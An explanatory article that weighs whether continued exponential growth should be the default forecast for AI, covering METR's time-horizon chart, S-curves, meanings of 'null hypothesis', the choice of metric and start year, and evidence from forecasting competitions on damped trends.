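# Should continued exponential growth be the default forecast for AI?

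## What the dispute is about and what "null hypothesis" means in it

Several quantities that people use to track artificial intelligence have grown exponentially for years: the computation used to train models, the money companies spend on it, and the models' performance on tests. Some forecasters hold that growth at the same rate should be the default forecast, and that sceptics have to argue against it. Others hold that continued growth is itself a strong claim, which those who make it have to justify.

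The chart they most often argue over comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how it works. METR has 228 software tasks and a figure for how long each one takes a professional engineer, mostly from timing engineers. It gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, that is about 4 minutes. METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. It first published the chart in March 2025 and kept adding models until Claude Mythos in May 2026, and the points lie close to a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the estimation method does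 not itself make the points line up.

Two people can read that line correctly and still disagree about whether to assume it will continue. One assumes it will until somebody shows otherwise. The other says it need not continue, because the points only record what has already happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. More data would help, but the dispute is partly about what a person may assume before the data come in.

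### Exponentials, S-curves and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal intervals of time. The review Inference compares this with steady addition. A quantity that starts at one and grows by ten at each step reaches 101 after ten steps, while one that starts at one and doubles at each step reaches 1,024.

A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double, and it stays constant as long as the growth is exponential. Something that grows by *x*% a month doubles in roughly 72/*x* months, a shortcut that *Exponentially counterintuitive* calls the rule of 72. At 10% a month, for example, it doubles about every seven months.

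On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. If a quantity starts at *y*₀ and has doubling time *T*, its value at time *t* is *y*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*). The base-2 logarithm of that value is log₂ *y*₀ + *t*/*T*, so exponential growth appears on these charts as a straight line with slope 1/*T*. The scale also makes large differences look small. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) gives METR's doubling time as about seven months, with hints of a faster recent pace, while a later reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gives 4.3 months. Over five years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 380 and the faster one by about 16,000.

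Nothing grows exponentially forever. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out almost exponential, passes an inflection point where growth stops speeding up, and levels off at a ceiling. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) uses the usual example of an epidemic, in which each patient infects others until hardly anyone is left to infect. If a town of 1,000 people starts with one case and the count at first doubles every week, the standard S-curve for the number of cases after *t* weeks is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−*t*)).

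| Week | Pure doubling | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 |

For the first five weeks, the two curves are too close to tell apart from case counts. By week 10, the inflection point, they differ by a factor of two. Three weeks later, the doubling curve puts the number of infections at eight times the town's population.

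### Baselines, reference classes and the two views

A baseline is the forecast a person starts from before using detailed knowledge of the case. For example, to forecast whether it will rain in a city on a given day next June, a person can look up how often it has rained there on past June days. If it rained on one in three, the baseline is a one-in-three chance. Those past June days are the reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the rate. Forecasting from such a record is called taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the mechanism of the particular case, such as by studying the pressure map the evening before.

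The outside view gives different forecasts depending on the reference class. Sceptics can cite earlier technologies whose growth slowed. The forecasting group AI Futures concedes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually plateaued. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* gives the stock example of Moore's law, the decades-long exponential improvement of computer chips, which ran into the physics of heat at the atomic scale. Those who expect growth to continue can cite the record of extrapolating from past trends. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* observes that a trend that has been steady for many years often holds for at least another year or two, and that people have made successful predictions this way.

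These two records do not conflict, because every growing sector can eventually flatten even if most steady trends continue through the coming year. Much of the argument about the "right" baseline arises because people have different time spans in mind and don't say so.

### Three meanings of "null hypothesis"

People on both sides call their own view the null hypothesis. The phrase has a narrow meaning in statistics, but they use it in two other senses.

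In statistics, a null hypothesis is a claim that a researcher tests to see whether the data justify rejecting it. The researcher calculates how often results at least as extreme as the observed ones would occur if the claim were true, and rejects the claim if that probability is very small, by convention under 5%. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, for example, the researcher would not reject the claim that it is fair, because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 34% of the time. But a coin loaded to land heads 80% of the time gives seven heads or fewer about 32% of the time, so a researcher who had started from that claim would not have rejected it either. Ten tosses were too few to tell which claim was true, and anybody who concludes that the coin is fair because the test did not reject fairness is relying on the choice of null hypothesis, not on the data.

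The straight line on METR's chart is in a similar position. Mathematically, an exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling. Statisticians would usually take the exponential as the null hypothesis, because it has one fewer parameter, and test whether the data require a finite ceiling. If they don't, the exponential is not rejected, but many S-curves with ceilings somewhat above the latest point would not have been rejected either if they had been tested as the null.

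Noise makes the bend even harder to detect. METR (2026) reported that its time horizons have historically been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, and by more for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.5 it estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the epidemic example, the doubling curve is twice as high as the S-curve at the inflection point, so a single reading that noisy could not reveal the bend before then. A series of readings does better because some of the errors cancel, but fitting a new exponential to slightly bent data gives a slightly lower slope, which hides part of the bend. *Straight lines on graphs* counts only about 20 effective data points on METR's chart, too few to separate a break in the trend reliably from a noisy continuation.

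The reanalysis that found the 4.3-month doubling time shows how this affects forecasts. It fitted four curves to METR's results, and all four fitted about equally well. One was an exponential, two could accelerate and did once fitted, and one levelled off. For the date when a model would complete month-long tasks half the time, the exponential gave September 2028 on average and one of the accelerating curves gave November 2027. The levelling curve almost never reached that point. In the comments, a METR researcher objected that including older data, back to 2019, would favour something close to the plain exponential. The author refitted the curves to all the data and still found little difference in how well they fitted.

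The second use of "null hypothesis" means a baseline, or starting forecast. A baseline is a belief with a probability attached, and it is judged by how often forecasts made the same way come true. Researchers can test a statistical null without believing it, so it can contradict their baseline. A drug trial, for example, tests the hypothesis that the drug has no effect, though the company paying for the trial presumably expects it to have one.

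"Null hypothesis" can also refer to the burden of proof, a rule about who has to argue. Courts presume defendants innocent because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one, and a judge who applies the presumption is not predicting that most defendants are innocent. Where the burden falls depends on how bad each mistake would be, which varies with who is deciding. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for attacks without waiting for agreement on how likely they are. A government could reasonably prepare for continued AI growth while thinking it less likely than not, and a bank asked to finance ten years of data centres could just as reasonably demand proof of that growth without contradicting the government.

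### Who holds which position

Alexander makes the fullest case for continuation as the default, and the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser has argued along similar lines. Alexander grants that every exponential ends, but complains that forecasters keep placing the bend at the time they are writing. He cites United Nations projections that falling birth rates would flatten out, and years of forecasts that solar power growth was about to stall. He therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI will never reach a given alarming level. That person must either model the process, with figures for things like data-centre construction and algorithmic progress, or explain why a trend they treat as a black box should not last about as long again as it already has (a rule of thumb called Lindy's law).

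That seems a fair demand to make of someone who says "never", but it has much less force against someone who says "I don't know". "The line will reach that level by 2030" is also as definite a claim as "it won't", so a rule that puts the burden of proof on definite claims puts it on both. Alexander's examples support the narrower claim that a feeling that growth has gone on long enough is poor evidence that it is about to stop. He describes them as a hall of fame of mistakes, so they show that such forecasts have failed but not how often.

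*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) takes the view that continued exponential growth is plausible but unproven, and that data alone generally can't rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. It argues that progress first came from making models and datasets larger, and that when this slowed, training models to reason through problems step by step became the new source of progress. On this account, forecasting continued exponential growth implicitly predicts that breakthroughs of that size will keep arriving. The paper calls this a natural expectation after a decade full of breakthroughs, but says it isn't guaranteed. (Other sceptics go further, list the things that must go right, and multiply the probabilities.) The paper became notorious for fitting an S-curve with an inflection point in the past. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation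 for American Innovation, 2026) claims that new models refuted this fit the day it appeared. Even if that is right, it counts only against that particular S-curve and doesn't settle whether the argument about breakthroughs is correct.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, come closer to outright rejection. They praise much of METR's technical work but object to how people use the graph, such as tweeting that within a year AI would handle most messy intellectual tasks longer than an hour. Another critical piece, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, attacked "straight-lines-on-graphs" arguments for early dates, but in a 2026 note its author admits to having apparently been wrong.

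Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends, wants to understand the mechanism behind AI progress before relying on the trend, though not out of scepticism. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. He objects to using it for tasks that AI cannot yet do, because they have no trend to extrapolate. He notes that a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do had no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions, so anyone extrapolating from it would have missed nearly everything that came to matter by 2025.

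For such tasks he reasons from the human brain, which proves that they are possible. By his estimates, developers can already match the brain's computing power and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. He supposes finding one will take between the computation spent so far, which he puts at 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45, a generous upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every power of ten in that range as equally likely. If cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three of the fifteen powers of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, giving a 20% chance of success. Halving that for doubts about the model leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he thinks the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

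The equal weighting is a way to handle not knowing the right weights, much like the black-box rules that extrapolators use. The thousandfold growth in computation is itself an extrapolated trend. This forecast from mechanism therefore still extrapolates a trend, but in one of the inputs rather than the output, where there is at least some hope of checking it against factories and budgets.

### The objection that extrapolation lacks a cause

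The physicist David Deutsch makes the general objection that a person who expects a statistical trend to continue, without a good account of what causes it, has explained nothing. AI revenue illustrates the problem. AI Futures extrapolated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, and found that it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. A reader can see the trouble with this only by knowing something about causes, such as who the customers are and what they can afford. AI Futures admit that there is something silly about the exercise, but they defend giving it some weight on the grounds that AI could in principle do everything, which is also a claim about causes.

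A defender of extrapolation might reply that the objection so far seems right only as a point about explanation, which is different from forecasting.

Sailors used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides. AI Futures' best guess, a modest claim that people can check, is that forecasts from quantitative trends have a better historical record than intuition alone.

Extrapolators mainly reply that a forecaster has to start somewhere, and that the alternatives are assumptions too. Even a forecast that "nothing changes" depends on what is held constant. Suppose the longest task that models can handle was one hour four months ago and is two hours today. A year from now, it will still be two hours if the level stays constant, five hours if the amount added every four months stays constant, and sixteen hours if the growth rate stays constant. Holding the level constant departs most sharply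 from the past because it requires progress to stop immediately, even though it sounds like the most cautious forecast. Forecasting that growth will level off soon requires more assumptions, because the forecaster needs a basis for both a ceiling and a date.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still decline to extend the trend as a single curve, because a baseline can be a spread of outcomes. Continuation would sit somewhere in the middle, with considerable weight on slower and faster paths, and the spread could widen with every year ahead. Alexander would probably not object, since he too says that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it, and he keeps his black-box rule for cases of ignorance. He and the sceptics disagree about how ignorant forecasters are about AI.

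An exchange between Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in the discussion *AI Timelines*, shows the remaining disagreement. Erdil expects unforeseen things to go wrong on the way to transformative AI, and thinks Kokotajlo's forecast leaves too little room for them. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he put his median for the full automation of remote work at about 20 years. Kokotajlo answers that this kind of correction suits project plans but not trends. He points out that nobody lowers the slope of Moore's law to allow for late projects, because the slope already reflects the delays of the engineers who produced it. This is a good answer if future problems resemble past ones in size and frequency, but the past slope doesn't account for a new kind of problem, such as a budget that cannot double again.

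## Choosing which quantity to extrapolate and over which years

Extrapolating a constant growth rate requires choosing a quantity and a date to start measuring it from. AI forecasters choose inputs, such as training compute and spending; measured capabilities, such as METR's time horizon; or outcomes people care about directly, such as revenue or how much research AI does on its own.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is among the easiest of these to count. Erdil expects cumulative computation to grow a thousandfold by 2030, or roughly fourfold a year. Spending can also be counted. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

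Neither figure measures the capabilities that the computation or spending produces. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and reported on 5 November 2026 that the models' benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so a forecaster who tracked only compute would have missed the change.

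Revenue, which AI Futures had growing 4.1-fold a year, is useful because companies have to count it, but it reflects prices, marketing and customers' habits as well as what the models can do. The amount of research that AI does unaided is closer to what most forecasters want to know. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That record is short, and a success rate of 46% can double only once more because it can't exceed 100%. To extrapolate such progress exponentially, a forecaster has to express it on a scale with no upper limit.

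### From successes and failures to hours

METR's time horizon is such a scale. METR's page of published measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains the method. METR usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the professionals who completed it. The geometric mean is an average on a logarithmic scale, so one hour and four hours average to two. Each AI model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This S-shaped curve falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

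If *h* is the horizon, *t* the length of a task and *β* the steepness of the curve, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). With a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 1, the chance is 80% for a 30-minute task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and this model's would be 30 minutes.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

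The horizon can grow indefinitely, because somebody could always set a longer task, but METR can make only a limited number of tasks to measure it. Of the 228 tasks in its suite, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) reports measured human times for only five of those and estimates for the rest. Suppose that all 31 took exactly eight hours and that the steepness is again 1. A model with a 16-hour horizon should then solve about 21 of them and a model with a 32-hour horizon about 25, so a doubling of the horizon would show up as only about four more solved tasks.

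This is why METR, when it added Claude Mythos to its chart in May 2026, also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Measurements are already very noisy below that level. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

The human times also contain errors, though METR's method treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several of these errors included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler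 could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could distort the doubling time too. Apart from that possible distortion, a forecaster can trust METR's doubling time more than its horizon estimates.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the result as showing that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

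A model's time horizon also depends on the conditions under which it works. METR's agents can reason in writing and use tools. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without writing out any reasoning, on 43 benchmarks from different fields. Under that restriction, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of roughly three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled only about once a year since 2019.

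### The same models on two scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because any single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. For instance, the early model GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and recent models get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Neither test can therefore track progress from GPT-2 to recent models.

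The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. It predicts that the model will score σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predictions depend only on the differences between capabilities and difficulties, multiplied by the slopes, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues put the zero at WinoGrande's difficulty and set that benchmark's slope to 1.

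On this scale, the best models' capability rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch AI publishes the index in larger units. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the index's growth as 14 points a year since late 2024, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 in OpenAI's internal version.

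The time horizon rises exponentially for the same models. Ho and colleagues found that a horizon of exp(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes, where *C* is a model's capability score, fits fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Their capability scores, the horizons the formula gives and the horizons METR published in January 2026 are as follows.

| Model | Capability score | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon |
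|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 min | 4 min |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 min | 60 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 101 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 214 min |

The ECI capability score rose by 0.17 from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, slightly more than the 0.14 it rose from o3 to GPT-5. METR's time horizon rose by between one and two minutes over the first step and by 93 minutes over the second. An increase of 0.55 in the score multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so if the score grows steadily by about that much each year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

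Capability has no natural unit that could settle whether it grows linearly or exponentially. Suppose someone defines a new score, *K* = e^*C*, and replaces *C* with ln *K* in Ho and colleagues' equation. The equation still predicts the same result for every model on every benchmark, but *K* grows exponentially where *C* grows linearly, so we cannot use benchmark results to choose between them. Seismologists also have two scales, since an earthquake's energy multiplies by about 32 for each extra point of magnitude, but they can express that energy in joules, a unit that means the same thing outside seismology. AI researchers have no comparable unit for capability.

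The time horizon is measured in hours of human work, a real unit that employers pay for, but those hours are not proportional to difficulty. A problem that is only somewhat harder can take a person many times as long. Treating the hours as amounts of capability would also imply, implausibly, that AI gained more between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 than in its entire history up to Opus 4.5. METR's January figure for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, and Opus 4.6 reached about 720 less than three months after Opus 4.5's release.

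The same multiple of human time doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

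Extending the ECI in a straight line and extending the time horizon as an exponential give nearly the same forecast, so the word "exponential" is less dramatic than it sounds. It is more useful to ask on which scale progress has been steadiest. Time horizons have grown fairly steadily on a logarithmic scale. METR found that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, which accelerates faster than an exponential.

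The ECI has other weaknesses besides its units. It assumes that one number can describe a model, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The index also depends on the available benchmarks, and people tend to write new ones that distinguish between current models. If recent benchmarks favor the skills that developers have been training, the index will rise faster even if other skills don't improve as much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a related concern from METR that Anthropic's version of the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify.

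### The choice of starting year

METR's time horizons doubled every 196 days when fitted from 2019 onward, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. MIT Technology Review uses four months, according to Newsroom America's summary. These rates all describe the same line of progress, so the table compares them from the same starting point of about 12 hours in February 2026. It also shows when each rate reaches 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of work.

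| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2028 | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (from 2019) | about 160 hours | early 2028 |
| 131 days (from 2023) | about 580 hours | June 2027 |
| Four months | about 770 hours | May 2027 |
| 89 days (from 2024) | about 3,600 hours | January 2027 |

Two years ahead, the fastest rate gives a horizon of nearly two years of full-time work, more than twenty times the one month given by the slowest. The forecast dates differ less, with the two rates reaching a month-long horizon about 13 months apart. For a year-long horizon, the gap grows to more than two years, from late 2027 to early 2030. Forecasters who seem to disagree widely about the level at a given date may therefore disagree much less about when to expect a given level, at least if it is only a few doublings away.

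The long fit uses more models and averages out more noise. However, its first three points, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, come from METR's older tasks because METR did not retest those models on the new ones. Developers also built them very differently from current models. The short fit describes current methods better but depends heavily on where it starts. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, the horizon rose only from about 3.5 to 5 minutes. It then rose to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is six doublings in 18 months, or one every three months. A fit that begins in 2024 starts near the end of a period of slow growth, which makes the line steeper.

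*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argues that the trend line combines two kinds of system. In its view, base models, which answer without a long stage of reasoning, topped out at tasks of a few minutes around 2023, and reasoning models then took over. If so, the recent rate comes from a new method, while the old rate mixes two methods. Either rate could be the better guide, depending on whether more new methods follow.

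Nguyen and Fithian's finding is another reason to be wary of fitting the trend from 2024 onward, because the best models crossed the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in those years. Later models were already past that stretch, and their horizon doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 nine months later. This is a rough estimate from two noisy points, but it suggests that the easy stretch explains some of the recent speed, though not most.

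Estimates based on even shorter periods differ too. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) puts the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR revised its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models' estimated horizons went down and recent ones' went up.

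The choice of models can also change the rate. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's finding about Anthropic's faster progress includes models the company had not released. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. The comparison years also matter. According to Infobae, METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later growth look like acceleration.

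A forecaster who picks the start date after seeing the chart can get nearly any doubling time between three and seven months. It is safer to set the rule for choosing the start date before seeing the chart, and to report the doubling times that other reasonable rules would give.

### From the line to the world

Even a perfect forecast of a metric might not tell people what AI will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* that nobody knows which value of a metric corresponds to a given real-world ability. Their example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers can extrapolate perplexity, but nobody could have said in advance what level of it would correspond to a given level of chess skill.

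Erdil sees the same gap in forecasts of economic outcomes. He criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu for estimating AI's effect over ten years from the tasks AI could already help with. Acemoglu estimated that about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, were open to automation, and that it would be profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. If each becomes about 18% more productive, the whole economy gains less than 1%. This method suits a technology that only gets better at what it already does, but Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it cannot yet do.

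Test results can partly indicate how well AI would do on real tasks that resemble the tests. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, without an experienced employee's background knowledge. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

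Critics think even this claim is too strong. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a computer can score every task, none requires dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* adds that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that the graph covers only software development. METR concedes much of this, and says that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

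If AI's performance on real work lagged behind its test performance by a constant factor, a forecaster could correct for that. A factor of eight is three doublings, so at four months per doubling, AI would reach a given task length on real work a year later than the chart suggests. A widening gap is a more serious problem, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He reports that the length of real research tasks AI can do at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

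OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical lengths for its two groups of tasks, fitting the kind of curve METR uses gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Both are far below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February, but the horizon doubles about every five months, which is within the range of METR's own rates. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success on the longer tasks improved proportionally more than success on the shorter ones. The 80% figures are unreliable because they lie well outside the task lengths OpenAI reported on, but they support the same conclusion as Naam's.

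Such data is an imperfect measure of progress. The Russian report repeats OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The average therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and it will rise if a company gives agents more of the work they are good at, even if the agents themselves don't improve.

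For tasks that require judgement, there may be no trend to extrapolate yet. As part of its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Without any successes, a forecaster can't compute a doubling time, so the time horizon gives little guidance for such work. That leaves fewer alternatives to Erdil's reasoning from the human brain, although its margins of error are wide.

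## Fitting the trend and putting error bars on it

After choosing a quantity and a starting year, a forecaster has to decide how to extend past growth and estimate how far off the result could be. There are three simple defaults. A no-change forecast repeats the latest value. A constant-growth forecast, which statisticians call a drift forecast, multiplies the latest value by the average past growth factor for each year ahead. A damped trend starts near the recent growth rate and gradually reduces it.

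Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, explains how the fading works. He developed the method with Eddie McKenzie in the 1980s, when he worked for the US Navy and worried about forecasts that overestimated demand for spare parts. Each year, the method multiplies growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, by a damping parameter φ between 0 and 1. Growth is therefore φ times the recent rate in the first year ahead, φ² times in the second, and so on. If training compute has grown fivefold a year and φ is 0.9, the three defaults give these multiples of today's compute.

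| Years ahead | No change | Damped trend | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 51 | 125 |
| 10 | 1 | 12,500 | 9.8 million |

The damped forecast never adds more than φ/(1 − φ) years' worth of growth at the old rate. That is nine years' worth here, so the forecast levels off at about two million times today's compute. Forecasters usually use software to fit φ to the data. A strong trend with little noise gives a value near 1, which makes the forecast almost the same as constant growth, while an erratic trend gives a lower value. The ratio φ/(1 − φ) also estimates how long trends in the series have lasted before changing, which is nine periods at 0.9 and one at 0.5.

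None of the three is best for everything. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the inflation-adjusted price of coal stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years and showed no long-term trend, so a no-change forecast would have been hard to beat. The same forecast would have been badly wrong for solar modules, whose price fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

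### Is damping the better default?

The largest tests of such methods are the M-competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis created. In the fourth, M4, the organisers held back the latest values of 100,000 series and asked entrants to forecast them, up to six years ahead for the yearly series. Earlier rounds used 1,001 and 3,003 series.

Methods that cut the trend have done well in forecasting competitions. *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* found that, on the original 1,001 series, damped smoothing and simple smoothing, which has no trend, both beat the "robust trend", a version of constant growth. Theta, which was more accurate than the damped trend in the third competition, also cuts the trend, because it amounts to simple smoothing plus half the slope of a straight line. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and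 Hendry (2019) put damping first in their list of principles. They also built a deliberately crude method that halves the average trend, usually on a logarithmic scale. Halving fivefold annual growth on that scale leaves about 2.2-fold a year, or 11-fold over three years instead of 125-fold.

Gardner and McKenzie used software to choose how much to damp the trend in each of the 3,003 series of the third competition. The software damped the trend in 84% of them, and in about half of those it left almost no trend. It left a strong trend undamped in only about 12%.

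Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, reviewed eight papers that compared damped with undamped forecasts. Damping reduced the error by 12% on average and helped in all but one of the papers. Their golden rule is to be conservative, which they define as being consistent with everything known about the situation, and this does not always mean forecasting less change. They treat Moore's law as an exception to damping because it had held for more than half a century and they saw reason to think its causes would persist. They write that assuming a slowdown without strong evidence that those causes had changed would not be conservative.

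Both sides of the AI dispute can use that exception, so how the golden rule applies to AI depends on the evidence about what is causing its growth. Someone who thinks that competition and investment will keep driving AI can treat its growth like Moore's law. Someone who thinks those causes are about to weaken can cite Armstrong and colleagues' advice to damp a trend heavily, or ignore it, when known causes push against it. In 20 yearly series where causes opposed the trend, ignoring the trend reduced forecast errors by 18% one year ahead and 40% six years ahead.

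They also recommend damping whenever the forecast covers a longer period than the historical data. The evidence for this is thin. Their figure of a 43% error reduction comes from one study, which forecast sales of new drugs from the average growth of similar drugs, so it tested borrowing from comparable cases, not damping. Gardner calls the advice too cautious, since he often has to forecast further ahead than his relevant data go back and has good reason to expect growth throughout. He also knows of no evidence for pulling a recent trend back toward a long-run one, and notes that any lasting change looks at first like a short-term departure. On METR's chart, pulling the trend back this way would move the 89-day doubling time since 2024 toward the 196-day one since 2019.

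The main evidence against damping comes from series with steady trends. In *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data*, Gardner and Diaz-Saiz (2008) compared methods on 261 monthly series counting telephone circuits in one US state, about two thirds of which declined steadily. Averaged over forecasts from one to 18 months ahead, the error was 6.19% for the robust trend, 6.23% for simple smoothing with a constant drift, and 6.84% for the best damped trend. Gardner overlooked these results when he later stated that the third M-competition was the only study in which another method beat the damped trend.

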